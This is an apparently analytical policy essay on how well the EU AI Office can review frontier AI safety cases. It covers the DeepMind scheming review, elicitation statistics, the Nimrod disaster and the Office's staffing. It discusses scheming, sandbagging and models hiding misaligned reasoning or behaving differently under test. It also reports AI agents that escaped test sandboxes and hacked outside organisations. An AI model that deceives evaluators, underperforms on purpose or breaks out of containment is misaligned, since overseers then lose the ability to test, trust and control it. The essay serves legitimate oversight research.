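Desk review is the first level at which anyone judges the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one such review step by step. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months, or four person-months in total, on Google DeepMind's published safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case.

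DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind said a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and the setting it operates in, to do such harm. Its tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of these requirements.

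The reviewers examined the claim before the test results. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included its tools and long-term memory. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Showing that a model is safe takes much less evidence if it drafts code for ten researchers than if it can change Android. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

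A safety case's claim can be clear and still be inadequate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that a developer can choose between a strong claim that is hard to support, such as "the model poses no cyber risk", and a weaker one that is easier to support, such as "the probability of losses above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage". An assessor who checks only whether the evidence supports the claim might approve one that is too weak.

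The assessor then looks for threats the developer left out. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that reviewers each work out possible routes to harm before reading the developer's or discussing them as a group, so that neither the developer nor a confident colleague steers them. Their own list included routes that need no scheming, such as staff relying on the model too much and letting safety checks lapse, or a model being unreliable in an important system. They also listed a model weakening Google's defences so that a later model can exploit the gap.

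Some of this lies outside what DeepMind set out to show, since its safety case was about scheming. But whoever decides on deployment needs those threats covered somewhere, and an assessor who reads only one document may not notice that no document covers them. METR found a similar omission in another Anthropic report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that the company's argument about AI systems that automate AI research overlooked the possibility that they could speed up research substantially well before they automate it fully. A safety case can omit a threat like that even if every sentence in it is true, so the assessor has to know the field well enough to notice the omission.

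### Do the inferences hold, and what would defeat them?

Once the claim and the threats are settled, the assessor examines each step of the argument. Barrett and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer claims that it would take its model offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack. The developer supports this with three smaller claims: its monitoring detects the attack within one day, its staff revise the safety case within five, and they switch the model off within one more. These claims guarantee the seven-day limit only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends. If the revised safety case waits two days for a board meeting, the developer could miss the deadline even though all three smaller claims are true.

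Developers should write such assumptions down, and where they have not, the assessor must find them. Circular reasoning is another common fault, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automated review, notes that reviewers usually do not tolerate it. For example, a developer might cite a test as proof that its model lacks an ability when the test's designers had assumed that AI systems lack it. Key words can also change meaning within a safety case. "Uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, may have a stricter meaning in the conclusion than in the developer's evidence.

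An assessor also has to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of a safety case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as the possibility that a model deliberately underperformed in a test. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim.

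The DeepMind reviewers saw two software failures as a possible rebuttal. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody at either company needed exceptional stealth to cause the damage, so the reviewers doubted that a scheming model would need it.

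CrowdStrike is a good example because ordinary controls let through a single bad change with enormous consequences. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that a scheming model has to get past people who are looking for sabotage. Defeaters need the same scrutiny as the safety case itself, because an assessor who raises weak ones will lose arguments with the developer.

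Their undercutting objection seems stronger. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They then wrote three counter-cases, or structured arguments that the safety case fails. In one, they objected to using test results to prove that an ability is absent. In another, they objected to relying on human oversight, since AI systems can work faster than people can review and many copies can fail in the same way at once. In the third, they argued that testing a product cannot replace checks on the organisation that makes it. The Code does not require developers to argue the strongest case against release, so the assessor at the AI Office has to do it.

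The reviewers were deliberately strict. They applied the standard for a deployment decision to a document that may have been a research exercise, and some of their criticisms concerned departures from the argument format they favour. Robin Bloomfield, who helped design the review, co-invented the method it used. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for being more explicit than most developers about the structure and weak points of its argument.

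The reviewers found some of the serious problems very early. They say that with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the safety case and asked for the missing analysis of threats before spending more time on it. A regulator that can demand information could do this, and it could save months. The speed of a full review depends a lot on who does it. METR sent Anthropic a first draft of its review two weeks after receiving the 2026 report, but it had reviewed a similar report the year before and could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel.

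### How much confidence remains

Some doubt survives every review, and it is tempting to express it as a number. Barrett and colleagues tried this with the seven-day example. The conclusion depends on seven components: three smaller claims backed by evidence, three assumptions that link each piece of evidence to its claim, and the assumption that the stages follow one another without delay. If the components are independent, the confidence in the conclusion is their product:

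P(conclusion) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

If the example's seven components are independent, an assessor who is 90% sure of each can be only 48% sure of the conclusion. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the assessor has to be about 99.3% sure of every component. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult for claims such as whether executives would really switch off a profitable model. A more cautious method adds the seven 10% doubts to get 70%, which leaves at least 30% confidence in the conclusion, whether or not the components are independent. For a target of 95%, the two methods require almost the same confidence in each component. The example is only a small fragment of a safety case, and a complete one would have many more components.

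These figures are low partly because of how they are calculated. A developer who splits one vague claim into five precise ones creates five places for doubt, so a more thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. The product method also ignores that pieces of evidence can support each other. Barrett and colleagues, like the method's inventors, therefore consider the numbers useful for comparing versions of an argument or finding where more work would help most, but don't treat them as absolute probabilities. Practitioners in a study that Barrett and colleagues cite were more sceptical still. Only one of the 19 had a positive view of putting numbers on confidence, and 13 had a negative one.

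Estimating the individual probabilities is also a problem. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a language model play experts, such as economists and policy analysts, and revise their estimates over several rounds. On 100 general forecasting questions, this panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. When asked about eight known objections to a published template for a cyber safety case, it gave seven a probability between 62% and 73%, and the answers varied by only a few percentage points when the researchers repeated the exercise. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and the 50 copies share the same gaps in knowledge.

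A separate verdict on each claim is probably more useful to a regulator than an overall percentage. METR rates whether the developer has given enough information, whether its reasoning is rigorous and whether METR agrees. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. With separate verdicts, the reader can see where the argument is weakest and the developer can see what to work on next. Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones from its first draft.

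### What zero successes can prove

Much of the evidence in a safety case consists of counts, and a desk reviewer can check which conclusions a count supports with a calculator. In an invented example, a developer runs a hacking exercise 30 times and its model fails every time. If the model's true success rate were 10%, the probability of 30 failures in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out success rates above roughly 10%, but not lower ones.

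The general calculation looks for the success rate p at which n straight failures would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The developer needs around 300 runs without a success to bring the limit down to about 1%. Even 1% may not be reassuring if an attacker can automate hundreds of attempts. If the 300 runs consist of 30 on each of ten exercises, they also provide little evidence about how the model would do on an eleventh.

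Suppose the developer does run the exercise 300 times, but gives the model poor tools and stops each run after ten minutes. If the model's true success rate under those conditions is 0.2%, the developer will see no successes about 55% of the time. It can then correctly report that the success rate in its test is probably below 1%. But a criminal group with better software and more patience gets the same model to succeed in 15% of attempts. Another thousand runs of the developer's test would not reveal this, because they would still measure how often the model succeeds with poor tools and little time.

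If an independent tester matched the criminals' set-up, 30 runs would have a 99% chance of producing at least one success. A small test by people skilled at getting the best performance from a model can therefore be more informative than a large one by less skilled testers. A desk reviewer can ask which tools the model had and how long each run lasted, and someone with the full records can see how many runs ran out of time. But only a new test can show how well the model does with better tools.

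Real evaluations have this weakness. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) cite research showing that prompts, extra software around the model and further training can all change test results meaningfully. They also point out that Meta tested how often Llama 3 complied with harmful requests but did not account for users cheaply removing its safeguards through further training. In 2026 METR objected that Anthropic had limited evidence on whether Opus 4.6 could hide its reasoning and had not used strong elicitation, such as training the model to hide it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a larger sample does not correct for that either.

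### The Nimrod safety case

A review can miss a fatal flaw even with expert staff and an independent adviser. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An RAF Board of Inquiry found that fuel had most probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on an exposed part of a hot duct.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the aircraft's safety case, according to extracts from the official inquiry published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *The Nimrod Review*. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

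Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that preparing it with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. In his account, those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that there had in fact been earlier incidents and warning signs. Haddon-Cave held BAE Systems substantially responsible and gave a share of the blame to QinetiQ, the outside reviewer, whose involvement had not fixed the problem.

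A good track record is still evidence. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but it examined the argument anyway. The people behind the Nimrod safety case used the track record as a substitute for analysis. An AI assessor could easily make the same mistake with the tenth model in a family after nine harmless ones, especially since the Code lets developers argue by comparison with an earlier model.

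One disaster cannot show how often safety cases fail, and the British government did not abandon them. It accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review*, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority, according to Haddon-Cave's (2009) statement on the review.

### Does the burden of proof make the assessor's job easier?

A small regulator may seem able to manage without much of this expertise, because the developer bears the burden of proof. The assessor only has to decide whether the developer has shown that the model is safe, not prove that it is dangerous. People can sometimes find a gap in a mathematical proof they could never have written, and one gap in a safety case is enough to send it back.

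An assessor can find gaps in a safety case and ask for more detail without knowing how to train a leading AI model. The DeepMind reviewers worked part-time and had very limited contact with the company, but they still found undefined terms and unsupported premises that its specialists had left in. METR got Anthropic to correct a factual error by asking for more detail.

The argument works much better for rejecting a bad safety case than for accepting a good one. To accept a case, the assessor must be satisfied that nothing important is missing, and the developer knows far more about what might be missing. Suppose a developer tries five different test set-ups, each with a 50% chance of revealing a dangerous ability. There is a 97% chance that at least one of them reveals nothing. If the developer reports only that one, the conclusion of its safety case may be wrong even though every number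 in it is accurate. The Code requires developers to report all relevant test results, but the developer is the first to decide which ones are relevant. An assessor who has run such tests will know that developers rarely stop at one set-up, and will ask about the others.

Barrett and colleagues describe how people who want to show that a system is safe tend to choose and interpret evidence in a way that favours that conclusion, which they can do without being dishonest. They propose appointing challengers who try to prove the opposite, much as a prosecutor opposes a defence lawyer in a trial. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. But this approach works best when the two sides are about equally skilled, because challengers who know much less than the other side will lose arguments they should have won.

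The burden-of-proof argument also assumes that an unconvinced regulator can refuse approval, as Britain's offshore regulator can. The AI Office cannot do this, so a model stays on sale while the Office only has doubts. The developer has to justify its decision, but the Office needs findings of its own that would hold up in court to force a change.

How much an assessor needs to know depends on the question. Spotting an undefined term takes far less knowledge than writing the safety case. Judging whether the testers drew out a model's full capabilities takes about as much knowledge as running the tests, because the assessor has to know what a better attempt would have looked like.

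## What capacity the AI Office has now

In the summer of 2026 the AI Office had about 145 staff. Roughly 40 of them were in the AI Safety unit, which has to judge the Model Reports. The unit is big enough to read what every leading developer sends it and to examine some of it in depth. It is much less clear whether the unit could catch a flaw that shows up only in raw test records or in a new test, partly because the Commission publishes very little about how the unit works.

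### How many people work there

Published staff figures for the AI Office differ, partly because they date from different months. *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a Transformer news report from around September 2025, put the Office at more than 125 staff, with plans to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

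At the end of July, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported a more precise count from a Commission official. That same week, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit at 36 people, and tportal, a Croatian news site relaying a Politico report, put it at 37. In October, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP article in The New Indian Express, still gave about 125 for the whole Office, which is probably the older figure from the Commission's website.

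| Date | Whole Office | AI Safety unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around September 2025 | Over 125 | – | Transformer |
| June 2026 | Over 140 | Over 40 | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 | Commission official, in Soares |
| Late July 2026 | – | 36 | The Next Web |
| Around 2 August 2026 | – | 37 | Politico, in tportal |
| October 2026 | About 125 | – | AFP, in The New Indian Express |

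The headcounts for the unit differ by only a few people. Some staff may have left over the summer, or Virkkunen may have counted trainees and officials on loan whom others left out. The slow growth of the whole Office matters more. It would have had about 160 staff by the end of 2025 if it had hired the 35 people it planned to and lost nobody, but seven months later it had 145.

By coincidence, the Commission also wants 38 extra staff. On 31 July, the Associated Press reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), published by ABC News, that the EU "is now expanding" the Office with 38 more people. But according to Soares, the Commission had only proposed these posts, and they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

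The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications by 8 September 2026 for about 40 contract posts during 2027. The Commission kept the right to cancel the posts if it did not get the funding. These are probably the same posts as the 38, although the Commission does not link the two figures. If so, none of the extra staff are likely to have started by December 2026.

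It is also too early to know how many of the 38 posts will be for safety work. The Commission intends to divide them mainly between the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit, depending on the candidates' strengths and the Office's needs. Some are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the Office will gain fewer than 38 technical reviewers, perhaps far fewer.

### Skills and leadership

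According to tportal, the Commission does not name most of the experts who will carry out investigations. Outsiders therefore have to judge the unit's skills from a few known hires and Virkkunen's statement that most of its staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

The known hires are good ones. Jan Brauner, the unit's first member, was previously a researcher at the University of Oxford and RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. Wout Schellaert ran safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor before joining the Commission in early 2025. People with these backgrounds probably know how a test can go wrong.

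Schellaert has since left, and Transformer found that at least two other members of the Office had moved to UK AISI in 2025. A few departures are normal, but they affect a small unit more, and such people are hard to replace because the Office pays well below industry rates. A reviewer who has followed one developer through several reports also knows which weaknesses it promised to fix, and a successor has to work that out from the files.

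The unit's strength in cybersecurity is useful because developers increasingly rely on sandboxes and monitoring, and the Office needs people who can tell whether a sandbox is likely to contain a model. But cybersecurity experts can't judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and the Commission has not published how many of its staff specialise in each of the Code's four named risks.

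In the recruitment notice, the European Commission asks for people who can test models, study their internal workings, protect their weights and audit developers, as well as experts in all four risks. The notice does not list safety engineers, who assess safety cases in industries such as nuclear power, though they could apply under auditing or risk management. Much of the criticism of Google DeepMind's safety case came from safety engineering, so the Office would do well to seek them out.

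The unit had no permanent head for its first year and a half. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole Office, ran it temporarily until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, December 2025). Delescluse is a long-serving EU official who had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and research funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

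The head of unit does not have to be the unit's best technical reviewer, and an official who knows the Commission well may be better at getting a decision through it. The long vacancy probably did more harm than the choice of candidate. While the post was vacant, the unit had to recruit its first specialists, help finish the Code and start its talks with developers.

The Office took even longer to find a lead scientific adviser. Applications closed in December 2024, and the European Commission announced in August 2026 that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer science professor, had taken the post (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). He will advise on testing and evaluating models, but also on innovation and adoption, so only part of his time will go to safety.

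### Budget, computing and secure facilities

The only publicly available budget figure is €46.5 million, which Transformer took from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. It covers the whole AI Office and does not show how much goes to checking the most capable models. UK AISI, which has no law to enforce, started with £100 million.

There appears to be no public figure for the computing power the Office can use to test models, and no public description of a facility where its staff could store a developer's unreleased weights or confidential test records. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed description of such a facility would help a thief. But the Office could publish the total computing power available to it without that risk.

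Despite this gap, the Office could run many tests on a developer's own machines, since evaluators may get access to the developer's infrastructure. It would then depend on the company it is examining for the equipment and much of the technical support. To re-analyse test records, the Office would still need its own secure place to store the data.

### The first formal requests

The Office first used its enforcement powers three weeks after it got them, when it sent formal requests for information to developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Virkkunen confirmed the requests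 in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the recipients.

According to Mondaq, one group of requests dealt with security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the Office's informal dialogues.

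Some reports don't separate requests about safety from those about copyright and transparency. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) described the Commission in October as reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq's account is more specific and probably right. If so, most of the known requests are about copyright and transparency, and the number of companies that had to answer questions about safety is not public.

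At least two of them seem to be OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) summarises that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but had not verified it. According to this summary, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. These may be the requests from August.

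This is the best public evidence of how well the Office reads technical documents. The Office reviewed what two leading developers had chosen to supply and concluded that it was not enough. It also chose its topics well. For example, it asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and an argument from safeguards often depends on the answer. Mätzler says the Office has "done its homework", but his firm sells compliance services and has an interest in presenting the regulator as formidable.

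The requests still provide little evidence of whether the Office can judge the answers, for instance by deciding whether a particular sandbox is good enough. The Office has not published its questions or its assessment of any reply, and by early December no fine or formal evaluation of a model appears to have followed. A careful review could easily take longer than three months, so this isn't necessarily a failure.

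### Getting access to Mythos

The Office's attempts to test Anthropic's Mythos model went less well. Pisonero Hernández reported that by June 2026 Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. But at the end of July The Next Web wrote that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some leading models, including Mythos.

The EU eventually tested Mythos. AFP reported in October that this had taken months and linked the delay to American export control orders. The exact date is not public, and it is unclear whether the AI Office, ENISA or a contractor did the testing, or what they found.

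Until 2 August 2026 the Commission had no power to compel access, so it relied on Anthropic to grant it voluntarily. It now has that power, but American export controls can still stop a company from complying. The Commission could in theory fine a developer for refusing access, but that would punish the company for obeying its own government. An EU official admitted to AFP that the problem could come up again.

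The Commission has promised a blueprint for access to advanced models. The blueprint will help if it settles in advance who may test a model, where, and under what security rules. The Office cannot fix this weakness by hiring, because more evaluators would not have lifted the American orders.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The incidents that led to the October investigation also exposed a legal problem. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent running on two of the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case that Google reported in September, in which a Gemini model guessed the credentials of real companies.

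All of this happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers therefore argue the Office has no power over such incidents. Four MEPs, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also consider the testing phase a gap in the law. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

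The exemption is clearly worded and does not include Regnier's condition about the internal market. But the Commission has two reasonable arguments. The first is that Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The second is that an exemption for testing before release is hard to apply to a model that is already out. One of the two OpenAI models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Next Web calls the company's flagship and which outside developers were already comparing with its rivals in July.

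The Commission's case is much weaker for a model that its developer has never released, and a court may eventually have to decide. Until then, a developer could refuse on legal grounds to answer questions about an internal test, and the Office would have to win that argument before its engineers saw any data.

The incidents also show how much the Office relies on developers to report their own failures. Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials say both companies informed them before going public. Both accounts can be true, because Benifei sits in the Parliament and the companies briefed the Commission. But the Commission seems to have learned of the incidents from the developers, not from its own monitoring.

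The European Commission has since asked its outside advisers for help. On 9 October it called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

### What the Digital Omnibus adds

While the safety unit dealt with these incidents, the Office also took on the wider remit that the Commission had proposed in the Digital Omnibus. For the products this remit covers, the Office now enforces the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices, as the European Commission explained in August. ChatGPT is one such product, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it.

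The AI Office is due to take on more tasks. New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent apply from 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A March draft of the Omnibus, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also gave the Office the option to run an EU-wide sandbox, where companies try out AI products under a regulator's supervision.

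The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. It could learn more from a tip from inside a laboratory than from a long report of test results. But staff have to read every message to find such a tip, and most messages will probably have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

The Omnibus also temporarily reduces the Office's workload by postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Much of the work that these rules later add will probably fall to Regulation and Compliance, which had 34 people in July. It will still affect the safety unit, because the two units are competing for the same new posts.

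### How much reviewing can the unit do?

The Commission has not published how many Model Reports it receives or how long its staff spend on each. A rough estimate is still possible, though every number in it is an assumption:

- Ten developers have models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI, Meta, Moonshot and DeepSeek would make ten, though not all of them necessarily qualify.
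- Each releases three models a year that need a full report and sends two substantial updates. That makes 30 reports and 20 updates.
- Of the unit's 38 staff, 25 can review technical arguments. Each works ten months a year after holidays and training and spends half of that time on reviews, which gives 125 person-months.
- An update takes one person-month.

The time needed to review a full Model Report is the hardest to estimate. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took four person-months and covered a single risk. A Model Report must cover at least four, so reviewing one at the same pace would take at least 16 person-months. Experienced staff who see similar documents every few months should be faster.

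| Plan for desk reviews | Person-months needed | Compared with the 125 available |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 reports at 16 person-months each | 500 | 4 times as many |
| All 30 reports at 8 person-months each | 260 | About twice as many |
| All 30 reports at 4 person-months each | 140 | Slightly more |
| 10 reports at 8 person-months each, 20 at 1 each | 120 | Just enough |

Under these assumptions, the unit can thoroughly review every report only if it covers all four risks in the time the DeepMind reviewers needed for one. Otherwise, it can thoroughly review about ten reports a year and read the rest quickly. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI similarly told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, because only about 35 people there work on enforcement.

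The fourth plan leaves almost no time for anything else. If five people need three months to re-test one model for one risk, the work takes 15 person-months, nearly as much as two thorough desk reviews. A serious incident could take just as much time. If the safety unit got 20 of the posts planned for 2027 and gave 15 of them to technical reviewers, it would gain 75 person-months a year, enough for five such re-tests.

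The averages also don't show shortages of particular skills. Suppose the unit has three biologists who each spend half their time on reviews. Together they have 15 person-months a year, which gives them about ten working days for the biological section of each of the 30 reports and leaves no time for updates or tests. If several reports arrive in the same month, a colleague from cybersecurity can't take over the biological sections.

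### Is that enough?

Critics of the Office's capacity rely on an argument that has four steps:

1. Judging a safety case properly takes a lot of specialist time.
2. The Office has less of that time than its workload requires.
3. It cannot make up the difference soon enough with outside help or new staff.
4. It will therefore miss serious errors that a stronger regulator would catch.

The first step is hard to dispute, and the Commission's own search for specialists suggests that it agrees.

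The second step has support across political groups. The conservative MEP Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. They had 72 in July 2026. Voss and Benifei were among five MEPs who wrote to the Commission in May 2026 that the Office's resources did not seem to match its tasks. Benifei later told AFP that the Office needed political backing and operational independence as well as technical staff. Christoph also points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most capable models, which also affects the third step.

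Regnier replies that the rules are "fully fit for purpose", and AFP reports the Commission's view that they have already made developers hand over information. This defends the Office's legal powers, which few of these critics doubt, more than its ability to use that information. Virkkunen's answer to Parliament is the better defence, because a unit of about 40 mostly technical people is a serious team for so few companies. The workload estimate suggests the unit is large enough for the leading models, provided its staff are not constantly busy with other work.

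On the third step, the Commission can cite the Scientific Panel, ENISA's support and its own hiring plans. The panel's 60 members outnumber the safety unit's staff, but they have other jobs, and the new posts will not help before 2027. How much of the gap outsiders can fill depends on what they are allowed to see and how quickly they can start.

The last step does not necessarily follow, because a regulator that picks the right documents to examine can miss very little. A developer that doesn't know which of its reports will be reviewed thoroughly has a reason to write all of them carefully, much as random tax audits encourage people who are never audited to file accurate returns. But this only works if a thorough review can find what a developer would like to hide. For claims about elicitation, that may require examining the raw records or running a new test, and the Office has given little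 evidence that it can do either.

### What the Office can do at each level of review

There is good evidence that the Office can check whether documents are complete. It identified more than 30 companies that had not published their training summaries, and it reportedly noticed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents left too much out. With 72 people in the two main units, it should be able to check every report for missing sections, as long as complaints about chatbots and deepfakes do not overwhelm the compliance staff.

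The Office can probably also do competent desk reviews of the leading models. The unit has people who have worked on model safety in industry, research and government, and its first questions were about important issues. Its reviews are likely to be better on cybersecurity than on biological weapons or manipulation, and it can give few reports beyond the top ten or so the same attention. The Office has not published any reviews, so this judgement is based on its staff and the questions they asked.

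The AI Office could re-analyse a developer's data, but this ability is unproven. The Commission can demand the records of test runs, and someone who has run evaluations at an AI company or a government institute should be able to find a broken run in them. It is not public whether the Commission has ever demanded such records or where it would store them.

The Office cannot yet rely on its own staff for independent re-testing. The delayed test of Mythos shows that the EU can get a leading model tested, but not that the unit can do it alone or quickly. By the estimate above, the unit could run one or two narrow tests a year if it gave up some of its thorough desk reviews. Testing several risks on each new leading model would need people and equipment from outside the Office.

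## Where the expertise is now: national institutes and third-party evaluators

Several organisations outside the AI Office already test the most capable models. UK AISI has the strongest public record among government bodies, although it has no regulatory power. The United States has a smaller government centre. A few private evaluators, such as METR, do similar work. Very little of this expertise is inside the EU, and most of the testing depends on developers choosing to grant access.

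### UK AISI's size and record

Published figures for UK AISI's size seem to conflict. Transformer reported about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May, gave roughly 100 employees. The article's figure probably counts only technical staff, because the AI Security Institute itself claims more than 100 technical staff. That is more than twice the AI Safety unit's entire staff.

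UK AISI also has a larger budget, at £66 million a year (about €75 million) compared with the €46.5 million reported for the whole AI Office. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026, the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, for example, that would raise its annual budget by about 60%.

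UK AISI has used these resources to test many models alongside its research. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) counted 16 by March 2025, when the AI Office had not yet evaluated any. A year later the total was more than 30, according to the annual report of DSIT, the British science department.

The workload estimate for the AI Office's safety unit assumed 30 releases a year that need a full Model Report. UK AISI, with about 100 technical staff, seems to have tested roughly half that number in a year, and it did not have to enforce a law at the same time. Even if the AI Office grew to that size, it would still have to choose which models to test.

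### How UK AISI hired its staff

The British government set up UK AISI to work "like a startup in the government". From the beginning, the institute looked for people who had worked at the leading AI companies. Petropoulos and Reddel write in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that both the British and American institutes made such hires a key measure of their performance. Within three months of its founding, UK AISI had recruited staff with a combined 50 years of experience at those companies.

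Its leaders have included Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team. It also gives younger specialists a lot of responsibility. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, was 25 when the New York Times visited.

**Pay.** UK AISI pays more than civil service scales allow, without changing those scales, by adding a "technical allowance" to the normal salary. An August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists a total of £145,000 at the top level, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 allowance.

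The best-paid technical staff at UK AISI and the AI Office may take home similar amounts. Transformer found AI Office salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, and EU staff pay very little tax on their salaries. At UK AISI, a salary of £145,000 (about $195,000) leaves about £89,000 (roughly $119,000) after British income tax and national insurance, before pension contributions. Pay alone therefore probably doesn't explain why UK AISI has found it easier to hire.

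**Nationality and hiring speed** probably matter more. The AI Office can only hire EU citizens and is under political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Its hiring takes several months, and Transformer reported that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. UK AISI says it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical roles. But the August post required a security clearance, and applicants for that clearance should normally have lived in the UK for five years, so the choice is narrower in practice.

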